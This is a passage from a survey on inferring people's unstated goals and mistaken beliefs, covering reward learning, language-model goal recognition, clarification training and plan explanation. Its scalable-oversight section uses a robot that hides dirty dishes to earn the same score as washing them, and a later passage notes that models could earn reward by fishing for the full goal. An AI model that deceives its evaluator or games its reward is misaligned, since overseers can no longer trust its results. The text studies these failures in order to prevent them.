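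The algorithm needs several known tasks. If a person only ever steers towards one target, their actions fit the belief that every key takes them straight there, but that belief can't also explain how they steer towards other targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T_H to outcomes that some action could really produce. This allows a person to confuse the left and right keys but not to believe that a key lets them fly through walls.

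In the simplest simulation, a program moved around a 7×7 grid with scrambled beliefs about its four keys. It might believe that the key for moving down would move it left. The learned dynamics became more accurate with more training tasks. The restriction helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from cell to cell. In another simulation, the user steered an object as if inertia didn't exist, and the algorithm correctly recovered this belief.

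The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with the assistant's help and 45 without it. To infer the players' beliefs about the game's physics, the algorithm compared their actions against 100 random physics settings and found that the actions would have made most sense in a slower game. The assistant then replaced each action with the one whose real result was closest to what the player seemed to expect.

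With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that they had learned the players' beliefs accurately. A simpler explanation is that the assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which makes the game easier for anyone with ordinary reflexes, whatever they believe about its physics. A comparison with an assistant that only slowed the game would have distinguished between the two explanations. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. This possibility hardly matters for an assistant, since the same correction helps in either case, but it matters more for a robot meant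 to tell people what they have got wrong.

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest using methods like this one to learn the human model before inferring the expectations behind a reward function. The tea robot could do this by asking how the user would want it to change a light bulb or fetch a book from a high shelf. If both answers involve a ladder, the user probably thinks the robot can climb. But a planning domain can contain dozens of actions, each with several preconditions and effects, while the learned dynamics in the continuous tasks had at most seven parameters. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong answers.

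Known tasks also take up people's time. In the user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), each person was asked for ten pieces of feedback on each of five known reward functions. That is 50 responses before a robot learns anything about the person's own goals. This time is easier to justify if people share the same misconceptions. In the Lunar Lander study, the assistant for each new player had learned only from earlier players, and training on the new player's own attempts gave the same model.

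### Learning beliefs and wishes together

A robot often can't set test tasks and has only the behaviour it has to interpret. It can then try to learn the human's beliefs and reward function together, but whether this works depends on what else it can assume.

A person uses two keys to steer a cart along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. When the cart starts in cell 2, they press "left", and when it starts in cell 4, they press "right". If they understand the keys, they want to reach the ends of the corridor and avoid the middle. If they think the keys are reversed, they want to reach the middle. A robot that wrongly assumes the person understands the keys will learn the opposite of their preference.

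Now suppose the robot knows that the person wants to reach a single cell. No cell is both left of cell 2 and right of cell 4, so the person can't have understood the keys. If they think the keys are reversed, only cell 3 fits. The robot has learned both the belief and the goal without a test task, because it knew the goal was a single cell. The same restriction doesn't help with the doors, where each possible goal is already a single item and the two explanations are symmetrical.

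*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) presents a general method for learning both. According to *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), the method estimates the person's internal dynamics and reward function at the same time using variational inference, which approximates an intractable probability distribution by finding the closest match in a simpler family. Gong and Zhang also showed that a method that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of the person's true preferences, as in the corridor.

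Reddy and colleagues got less encouraging results from learning beliefs and rewards together. In their grid with scrambled keys, they compared three ways of learning a reward function from a confused user. Assuming that the user understood the keys didn't work. Learning the user's beliefs first, from known tasks, led to accurate rewards. An adapted earlier algorithm that learned both at once did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. They note that their own algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct dynamics too hard to find. A likely reason is that the reward function can take any value in each of the 49 cells, which leaves too many ways to explain the same behaviour, as with the person in the corridor who might want both ends.

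Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that people make particular kinds of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this approach as Bayesian inference that identifies specific biases and the person's preferences together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that.

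Suppose a person values a salad at 10 and a cake at 6, and divides each value by one plus the delay in minutes. The salad bar is five minutes away, and the cake shop is three minutes along the same route. When they set out, the salad is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the cake 6/4, or 1.5, so they head for the salad. At the door of the cake shop, the cake is worth 6 and the salad, still two minutes away, only about 3.3, so they buy the cake. The constant discount factor γ can't produce this change of mind, because it reduces both values by the same proportion for each minute of delay.

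An observer who treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person prefers cake. If the observer assumes that people choose what they prefer nine times out of ten, five cakes in a week make that conclusion 59,049 times as likely as the alternative. An observer whose model includes discounting can still infer that the goal is salad. The observer can also use the repetition to rule out ignorance, since someone who was unaware of the shop on Monday can't still be unaware of it on Friday. But the model corrects only for biases that its designers thought of, so the observer will still treat any other systematic mistake as a preference.

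### Does feedback from real people depend on their beliefs?

All these remedies assume that false beliefs affect the feedback people give. Shaheen and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told everyone this goal and kept it fixed, but varied what people believed about the ground.

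They randomly assigned each participant to one of two landscapes, dry grass or ice, and to one of two written descriptions. One stated that the ground was stable and Elfie would not slip, and the other stated that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither description told participants which route to choose. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so nothing that happened in the game could change their beliefs.

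After reading the description, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways:

- choosing between two routes
- correcting a route by dragging points on it
- stopping Elfie with obstacles, which made her plan a new route from there

The researchers scored all the feedback on one scale, by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, here the belief about slipping. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, of the safe description compared with the dangerous one.

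| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Description on perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| One standard deviation more perceived risk on caution in feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| Description on caution, through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 95% confidence interval for the effect through perceived risk | −0.92 to −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.15 |
| Description on caution, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

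The combined effects of the safe description made feedback less cautious by about 1.07 standard deviations on grass and 0.99 on ice. This is a large change for people who all had the same goal. A robot that assumed they understood the ground correctly would have to attribute the change to different goals.

The total effect is the strongest evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. They didn't randomize perceived risk, so the share of the effect that passes through it is less certain. Among people who read the same description, those who thought slipping was likely may also have been more cautious by nature, and caution is partly a preference. Perceived risk accounts for about 56% of the total effect on grass and 33% on ice. The rest may come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or from beliefs that a single five-point rating didn't capture.

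Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. They also conclude that the effect is the same in both landscapes, but their data don't establish this. The interval for the difference between the two indirect effects runs from −0.64 to 0.10, which includes zero but also a difference larger than either effect.

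The researchers designed the experiment to make beliefs matter, using two starkly different descriptions and maps on which the best route for stable ground was far from the best route for slippery ground. A false belief will have less effect where it leads to a similar route to the true one. They didn't train a robot on the feedback, so the study doesn't measure how much worse a robot would behave as a result. It does support earlier work by Dandekar and colleagues (2025), which they describe as showing that people's preferences between an agent's behaviours depend on what they think the agent can do.

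### When an approximate belief model is enough

Even people who understand the environment may be wrong about what an AI system did in it. Lang and Forré address this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a theoretical paper on supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check. They propose that the system model what an evaluator believes happened and interpret the evaluator's feedback as a judgement of that.

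For example, suppose an evaluator scores a robot's cleaning and cares about two things, clean dishes and a clear counter.

| What the robot did | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Washed the dishes and put them away | Dishes clean, counter clear | 5 |
| Hid the dirty dishes in a cupboard | Dishes clean, counter clear | 5 |
| Hid the dirty dishes, but the evaluator opened the cupboard | Dishes dirty, counter clear | 2 |

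If a robot takes the first two scores at face value, it concludes that hiding dishes is as good as washing them. If it models the evaluator's beliefs, it learns only that clean dishes and a clear counter are together worth 5. It can't tell how much of the 5 is for the dishes, because the evaluator has not yet believed that one was true without the other. The third score shows that the clear counter is worth 2 and the clean dishes are worth 3, so hiding the dishes was never worth more than 2.

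*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* examines when such ambiguity remains, and proposes a relaxed requirement, "belief model covering", for when the robot has no exact model of the evaluator. Roughly, the robot's model may be broader than the truth as long as it can represent what the evaluator believes and values. If the model also includes whether the kitchen smells of soap, which this evaluator never thinks about, the robot will learn from enough varied feedback to give the smell no value. But if the model leaves out whether the dishes are clean, no amount of feedback will correct the mistake. A broader model is therefore safer, but it needs more data and may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might stand in for evaluators' beliefs, which would give robots a broad model that nobody has to write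 by hand.

How accurate the belief model has to be also depends on the decision. If the robot at the pantry can bring both tea and coffee, it doesn't need to know which one the person wants. If it can bring only one and considers both equally likely beforehand, it should bring tea whenever the person is more likely than not to know where things are. The choice is the same whether that chance is 60% or 99%, although the robot will be wrong more often at 60%.

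The requirement is stricter when the action conflicts with what the robot already knows. Suppose this person wants coffee four times out of five. When they reach for the left door, tea is the better guess only if the chance that they know where things are is above 83%. A rough estimate of 95% would be good enough. If the estimate is 80% to 90%, which falls on both sides of the threshold, the robot should test the person's beliefs or ask which drink they want.

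## How well do language models find unstated goals?

In the tea example, the planning algorithm gives climbing the ladder the same weight as good leaves because its models don't describe what people usually want. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they might supply that knowledge. They can also generate questions for the user in plain language.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can find unstated goals. They kept the setup of the goal alignment problem but replaced the planning algorithm with a language model. The model had to name the true goal exactly, but it didn't have to work out how the robot could achieve it.

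### Five hundred planning problems

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Childsnack (preparing snacks), Driverlog, Rovers and Satellite. Each problem's complete goal had two to six required facts. They hid one to five of these from the robot at random, and added two to four false facts to the human's version of the initial state. On average, the complete goal had four or five facts, the robot's goal included two of them, and the human's plan had 8 to 11 steps.

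The language model received both versions of the problem, the preconditions and effects of every action, and the human's plan. This was enough information to simulate the plan in the human model and find the final state the human imagined.

Finding hidden facts is much easier than getting a whole goal exactly right. For example, the human might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the gripper, while the robot knows only about the first.

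| Answer | Hidden facts found | Whole goal right? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on 1 | 0% | No |
| 5 on 1, 3 on 4 | 50% | No |
| 5 on 1, 3 on 4, holding 2 | 100% | Yes |
| 5 on 1, 3 on 4, holding 2, 4 on 6 | 100% | No |

The first answer contains a third of the true goal, but only facts the robot was already given. Sikes and Sreedharan therefore advise caution about scores that count given and unstated goal facts together.

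In the first experiment, each model was simply asked what the human's goals were. These results are for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that finished most of the problems.

| Domain | Gemma: hidden facts found | Gemma: hidden set right | Qwen: hidden facts found | Qwen: hidden set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% | 18% | 44% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 24% | 52% | 25% |
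| Driverlog | 37% | 32% | 66% | 45% |
| Rovers | 48% | 29% | 75% | 56% |
| Satellite | 30% | 8% | 55% | 15% |

Qwen did best in Rovers, where it found 75% of the hidden facts but got the whole hidden set right in only 56% of problems. This gap is expected, because the Rovers problems hid two facts on average, and a model with a 75% chance of finding each would find both 56% of the time. The Satellite problems hid about three, which partly explains the low scores there. A model with a 55% chance of finding each fact would find all three 17% of the time, close to Qwen's 15%.

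Under the stated rule, an answer with extra facts can't count as having the hidden set right, but the published scores aren't always consistent with this rule. In the second experiment, a third model, Mistral-Small-24B, added extra facts to 88% of its Blocksworld answers, so at most 12% could be right, yet 33% were counted as right. The scores for the whole goal have no such conflict, so they are a safer measure of exact answers. On that measure, Qwen's best score was 52%, in Rovers, and Gemma's worst was 4%, in Satellite.

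All these percentages exclude problems that a model didn't finish because it reached the 20-minute limit or the input was too long. Qwen finished 66 of the 100 Rovers problems, so its 52% amounts to 34 correct answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model finished 34 of the 500 problems.

No model asked a question in this experiment. Sikes and Sreedharan conclude that language models rarely ask questions unprompted, but the result is weak evidence for this because the prompts requested a final answer in a fixed format and nobody was there to reply to a question.

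### What happened when the models asked

In the second experiment, the researchers told each model to write questions about the human's goals. On average, Gemma wrote two questions per problem, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most were about how the plan related to the goals, such as why the plan contained steps that the stated goal didn't need. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the human and answered all the questions together. The model that wrote the questions then received the answers and tried again to name the goal.

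| Domain | Gemma: whole goal right, before and after asking | Qwen: whole goal right, before and after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

Gemma's improvement in Blocksworld is far too large to be due to chance, but its average in the other four domains barely changed. Qwen did worse in four of the five domains. Its drop in Rovers, from 34 correct answers out of 66 to 24 out of 65, might by itself be due to chance. These figures compare prompts with the same wording. With a second wording, Gemma's score in Blocksworld rose from 11% to 47% and Qwen's in Rovers fell from 43% to 32%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one wording.

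Extra facts explain part of the decline. Across the domains, the share of answers with at least one extra fact rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. In Rovers, Qwen's share rose from 5% to 34%. A robot acting on these answers would do more of what the human wanted in some problems, but it would also more often pursue goals the human did not have.

The simulated human was a poor stand-in for a real one. Its prompt contained the true goals and the questions, but not the plan or the human's beliefs, so it made up its explanations of why the plan included a given step. It also sometimes answered as if the robot had the same full list of goals. When asked about further goals, it might reply that there were none beyond those already listed, even though the robot's list was missing some.

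At other times the respondent listed every goal. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge that this partly defeats the purpose of the experiment, since the model no longer has to infer anything. The low scores are more striking because a model could ask unlimited questions of a respondent that knew the whole goal, so it could have requested the complete list and copied it. The best result was still only 47%, so the models must have asked the wrong questions, received bad answers, or failed to use good ones. The published scores don't separate these causes.

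### A check the models didn't get

Sikes and Sreedharan state that the true goal lies within the imagined final state, but their prompts don't mention this, and they don't describe checking the answers against that state. An ordinary program could simulate the plan and delete any proposed fact that is false in the final state.

Such a filter would help only when extra facts were the sole mistake, and it would miss extra facts that are true in the final state. It might still have changed the results after questioning. In Rovers, 37% of Qwen's answers were then fully correct and another 34% contained extra facts, so a filter could have raised its score to as much as 71%. Before questioning, it could have raised the score from 52% to 57% at most.

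The experiment also lacks a comparison with a conventional planning method, so it is hard to say how good a score of 52% is. Several goals can produce the same plan, so even a perfect reasoner would get some problems wrong without asking the human.

The test also doesn't show whether general knowledge about people helps. The goals were random combinations of facts, so knowing about people doesn't help a model guess which arrangement of blocks someone wants. In the bank example, a model might use such knowledge to guess that a customer doesn't want to empty their account to pay the rent early. The test mostly measures whether a model can follow a formal plan through a long list of facts, which planning programs already do perfectly.

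All the models tested were small or medium-sized and publicly downloadable, so we can't reliably infer from the results how well the strongest systems would do. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial models next.

### Choosing from a list of goals

Models can do much better when they choose from a list of goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the standard goal recognition problem, in which the candidate goals are supplied. The models saw no worked examples ("zero-shot") and had to give each candidate a probability, then return the one they rated highest, or several if there was a tie.

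The 1,879 problems came from four domains and averaged about 14 candidate goals each. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that counts landmarks. In the table, accuracy is how often the returned set of goals included the true one. Precision also penalises longer sets, so a set of four that includes the true goal scores a quarter of a point.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Precision with 10% | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with all |
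|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

When shown only a few actions, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark program only because it named more goals, nearly five on average compared with the program's 1.3. When shown the whole plan, GPT-OSS was about as accurate as the program and slightly more precise. GPT-4o hardly improved when given ten times as many actions. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general expectations about the domain and failed to update them.

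Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own computer, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests. This is probably because GPT-OSS wrote much more before answering. It produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, much of which must have been the required scores and explanation. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason privately had to give its scores before working through the evidence. GPT-5.4's score is therefore a poor guide to how well it could do with more time to think.

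Blocksworld and Driverlog appear in both studies. With the full plan and a list of candidates, GPT-OSS included the right goal in 99% of Blocksworld problems and 100% of Driverlog ones. Without a list, Qwen3.5-27B got the whole goal right in 19% of Blocksworld problems and 39% of Driverlog ones. We can't attribute the whole gap to the list, because the models and scoring also differ and the human in the Qwen study had false beliefs. But the gap fits Ma and colleagues' results with ordinary sentences, where producing the candidates was the hard part.

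Some of the failures are especially relevant to mistaken plans. Gusmão and colleagues didn't tell the models that actions might be missing from the record, so a sequence with gaps could look impossible. GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same probability in response, and Qwen3.5-9B once labeled the sequence impossible and gave no answer. A ladder plan is always impossible in the robot's world, so a model that reacts this way would infer nothing about the human's goal from such plans, even though they reveal the most about it.

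### Rewarding useful questions

Gemma and Qwen had no special training in asking questions. Several groups have tried using reinforcement learning to train language models to ask them, and the main difficulty is deciding which questions to reward.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much the answer helps a model predict the user's true goal. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and L the number of tokens in a written description of the goal G*, the reward is

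R = (1/L) × [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)].

If the typical probability that the model gives each token of the description rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after the answer, the reward is log(0.60/0.50), or about 0.18. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and it can be negative if a question brings in distracting information.

During training, the simulated user reveals details only when asked specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking "anything else?" and waiting for the user to recite the goal, much as DeepSeek did in Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments.

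Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent doing customer-service tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and each task took only 0.3 more steps. The gain is small partly because most failures had causes other than vague requests. One agent succeeded 15.4% of the time on vague requests, 17.8% with the question-asking model, and 18% when given the user's full intentions at the start, so the questions achieved almost all the improvement that clarification could provide.

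A simpler approach is to have another language model judge whether a question is relevant, precise and helpful. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used such a judge to train a model for booking tasks, and success on a standard set of dialogues rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. When Deng and colleagues trained with a judge, it helped as much as their own reward on the retail tasks they had trained on, but success on airline tasks dropped to 8%, compared with 14.3% without any questions. The two findings may be compatible, because Acikgoz and colleagues built their training dialogues from the same collection they used for testing. A model trained with a judge may learn to ask questions that sound good in a familiar setting without learning what information is missing in a new one. The airline test had only 50 tasks, though, so this explanation is tentative.

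### Knowing when to ask

A useful assistant also has to answer clear requests without asking for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) combines a reward for informative answers with one for deciding correctly whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 points if it answers an ambiguous request without asking, or if it asks about a clear one. It gets no points for answering a clear request without asking.

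On a set of questions about financial tables, the larger model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The same model never asked when it was trained only to imitate example conversations. With prompting alone, it asked for clarification on clear questions more often than on ambiguous ones.

Because only 16% of the questions in this set are ambiguous, asking for clarification on 26% of the clear ones would make about three in five of the model's requests unnecessary. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

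Developers who can only reach a model through a company's paid interface can't train it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a prompt for them that makes the agent separately score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from a vague one. If the uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

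Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of them. On the household tasks, agents with extra instructions had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) 73% higher than agents that reported a single confidence score and then discarded it, and 36% higher than agents that kept a record of their scores. But over all the benchmarks, including those with nothing to clarify, their average success rate was 27.0%, against 28.6% and 27.8% for the two simpler kinds of agent, apparently because the extra instructions distracted them from their work.

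GPT-5.1 asked for clarification far more often when the omission was obvious. It did so on about 48% of the incomplete household tasks, which were requests like "put a mug somewhere", but on only about 10% of the incomplete shopping tasks. For the shopping tasks, Matsnev had removed details such as the colour or material but kept the product and the price limit, so a request for shoes under $50 still looked complete.

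None of these tests includes a user who is mistaken about what the agent can do. The simulated users know which detail they left out and supply it when asked. The agents are therefore learning to handle forgotten or unmentioned details, and it is not yet known whether the same training would help with wishes that a person assumes will be fulfilled anyway.

### Looking before asking

Sometimes the agent can find the missing detail without asking the user. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant whose user asks it to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, which the agent will also order unless it checks the cart first and removes them.

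The system pauses the agent before any action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. A second agent then rereads the record of the task and looks up missing information, using only commands that change nothing. If it finds evidence that conflicts with the action, it blocks the action and gives the evidence to the first agent, which tries again.

With GPT-5-mini, the system raised the success rate on the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, from 42.0% to 62.6%. Part of this improvement comes from the system's checks catching technical mistakes, such as assuming the wrong file format, rather than from a better understanding of the user. In 30 sampled failures without it, the agent had neglected to look something up in 11 and had overlooked information it already had in 10.

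The bank's chatbot could use the same method. If the customer always pays the rent by credit card at the end of the month, it can learn this from their records before doing anything with the current account. It would still have to ask a new customer, whose records contain no such pattern.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it.

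OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, treats misunderstood requests as a safety risk for models that take actions. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The user never said to keep the files, probably because it didn't occur to them that the assistant might delete everything. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

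That wording leaves the model to judge how often to ask, and the trained systems still make many mistakes in that judgment. But the rule directs the model's attention to its actions as well as to gaps in the request, which helps when the request looks complete. Deleting the files is safe only if the user doesn't want them, while moving them into a folder tidies the desktop either way and is easy to undo. An assistant that moves them might therefore not need to ask.

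## When is it better to change the human's beliefs or the environment?

Inference compensates for the mismatch between the human model and the robot model. Sometimes it's easier to reduce the mismatch or prevent it from doing harm. The robot can correct the human's beliefs or act as the human expects, or a designer can change the robot's environment.

### Explaining what the human has wrong

Suppose the guide tells the tourist that a metro line runs straight to the museum. The tourist now knows that not every route crosses the river, so they have a reason to state their previously unstated goal of crossing it. Similarly, the supervisor with the two switches could choose the right reward after learning which switch is which.

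Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search for corrections like this. They break each model into small statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". A correction adds or removes one statement in the human model, and it must agree with the robot model. The robot starts with a plan π that is optimal in its own model and looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes π optimal in the human model too:

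C(π, M) = C*(M).

Here M is the corrected human model, C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in it.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm (which also lowers its torso), moves, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger thinks the tucking is a wasted step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right.

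The person still doesn't know about the torso. If they later learn that the robot must crouch to move, but not that tucking makes it crouch, the plan will look wrong again. To prevent this, the robot can give a longer explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot. Here, it would need to explain both that moving requires crouching and that tucking makes it crouch.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on human models from which they had randomly removed preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld and Rover, where the models differed in ten ways, one to three corrections were enough. In Logistics, the robot had to explain at least four of the five differences. The search also slowed sharply as the number of differences increased. For one Blocksworld problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

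These tests involved no people, and the method assumes that a person can work out the best plan from the corrected model. The smallest set of corrections also may not be the most useful. Several sets can be the same size, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of them more than others.

### When an explanation misses the goal

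The tea example shows a gap in this method. If the robot plans to use the poor leaves, its two-step plan is already optimal for "tea is made" in the human model. The smallest explanation is therefore empty, so the robot tells the user nothing before the tea arrives.

Adding the user's real goal to the human model doesn't fix this. Chakraborti and colleagues let the robot correct the goal in the human model, but every correction must agree with the robot model. The robot would therefore "correct" the user by removing the good leaves from the goal. That might prompt the user to object, but the robot's version of the goal is the one that needs correcting.

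Explaining why the robot can't follow the user's plan would be more useful, but the effect depends on what the robot says. If it says only that it can't climb, the user may conclude that the good leaves are out of reach and settle for the poor ones. If it adds that its arm reaches the top shelf, the user can ask for the good leaves.

The user could also start this exchange. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes letting people ask why the planner didn't do something else, and turning each question into a constraint on the planning problem. If the tourist asks "why don't we go over the bridge?", the guide can plan a route that crosses it. The tourist is exploring an alternative, but the question also gives the guide a strong hint about what the tourist wants.

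### Acting as the human expects

Explicable planning changes the robot's behaviour rather than the person's beliefs. In Chakraborti and colleagues' version, the robot chooses a plan that achieves the goal in its own model and is close to optimal in the human model. For the tourist, that means walking. If the walk takes 40 minutes and the metro takes 10, the trip is half an hour longer, but the tourist sees the river and the centre without having to ask.

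The robot can also learn from examples what people expect. According to Sikes's 2025 master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, a 2017 method by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues learns to label the robot's actions and uses the labels to calculate how explicable and predictable a plan is. Another approach learns a measure of distance between the robot's plan and the plan a person expects.

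In the kitchen example, the robot may make different tea depending on which of these versions it uses. The two-step plan with the poor leaves is perfectly explicable if the robot looks only at the cost of "tea is made" in the human model. If the robot instead tries to stay close to the plan the user described, it might fetch the ladder, place it at the cupboard, and then use its arm where the user expected it to climb. This gets the good leaves but takes five steps instead of three.

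A robot that matches only the expected outcome can leave the ladder where it is and go straight for the good leaves. But under the same rule, the guide could take the metro, because both routes end at the museum. So matching the whole plan is safer when people may care about what happens on the way, if the robot can carry out something close to that plan, while matching the outcome is better when the robot has to do the task in its own way.

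### Changing the setting to reveal a goal

Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced goal recognition design in 2014 to make people's goals easier to infer from their actions. According to *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), they measured how hard a goal was to infer by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of decisions an agent can make without revealing its goal. They reduced this number by removing some of the available actions.

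Suppose someone enters a kitchen divided into square tiles. The tea is three tiles ahead and two to the left, and the coffee is three ahead and two to the right, so both are five steps away. A person taking a shortest route to either one can walk three steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is three. If a table blocks the tile directly in front of the door, they have to step left or right immediately, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to zero without making either route longer.

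This helps only if the person's goal is on the robot's list of candidates and leads to different actions from the others.

### Changing the setting to prevent surprises

In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) change the environment for a different purpose, to bring the robot's final state closer to the one the person expects. In an example from Sikes's thesis, a greenhouse worker asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The worker expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire. Covering the lamps or removing the hose beforehand would have prevented the fire.

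Goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in only one of the two final states:

GSD = T(π_H, I_H, D_H) Δ T(π_R, I_R, D_R).

Δ is the symmetric difference, which contains everything that belongs to only one of the two sets. If the divergence is empty, the robot has reached exactly the state the human imagined. If the upper bound on the true goal also holds, the robot has achieved every unstated goal without having to identify any. The divergence also counts facts the human didn't expect, such as a fire. The upper bound ignores these facts unless the designer has added negations.

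The size of the divergence can be misleading when it isn't zero. These are the results for the simplified tea example, in which the user imagines that all four facts will be true.

| What the robot does | Facts that differ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the poor leaves | Good leaves, ladder climbed, ladder at cupboard | 3 |
| Uses the poor leaves and puts the ladder at the cupboard | Good leaves, ladder climbed | 2 |
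| Gets the good leaves with its arm | Ladder climbed, ladder at cupboard | 2 |
| Gets the good leaves with its arm and puts the ladder at the cupboard | Ladder climbed | 1 |

The measure treats all facts equally, so bad tea with a ladder beside it scores as well as good tea without a ladder. Sikes acknowledges this and suggests that future versions distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones.

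### How the design algorithm works

The designer often doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes calculates the smallest and largest divergence over every pair of plans that achieve the stated goal, one in the human model and one in the robot model. The true divergence lies between these bounds. For the request "make tea", they are zero and three, which rules out nothing. Sikes also suggests approximating the divergence by subtracting the lower bound from the upper one, but this measures only the uncertainty about the divergence. If every pair of plans differed by exactly three facts, the subtraction would give zero even though the divergence is three.

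A planner can find each bound by solving one combined problem that contains two copies of every fact, one for the human's model and one for the robot's. The planner achieves the goal in the human's copy, then in the robot's, and then compares the copies fact by fact. To find the lower bound, Sikes penalizes each disagreement more than any possible plan, so the planner finds the pair of plans with the fewest disagreements. Penalizing agreements instead gives the upper bound.

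The algorithm then looks for the smallest set of changes that brings the lower bound to zero and the upper bound within a chosen limit:

1. Allow one change.
2. Find a set of that many changes after which at least one pair of plans ends in the same state.
3. Calculate the upper bound. If it is within the limit, return the set.
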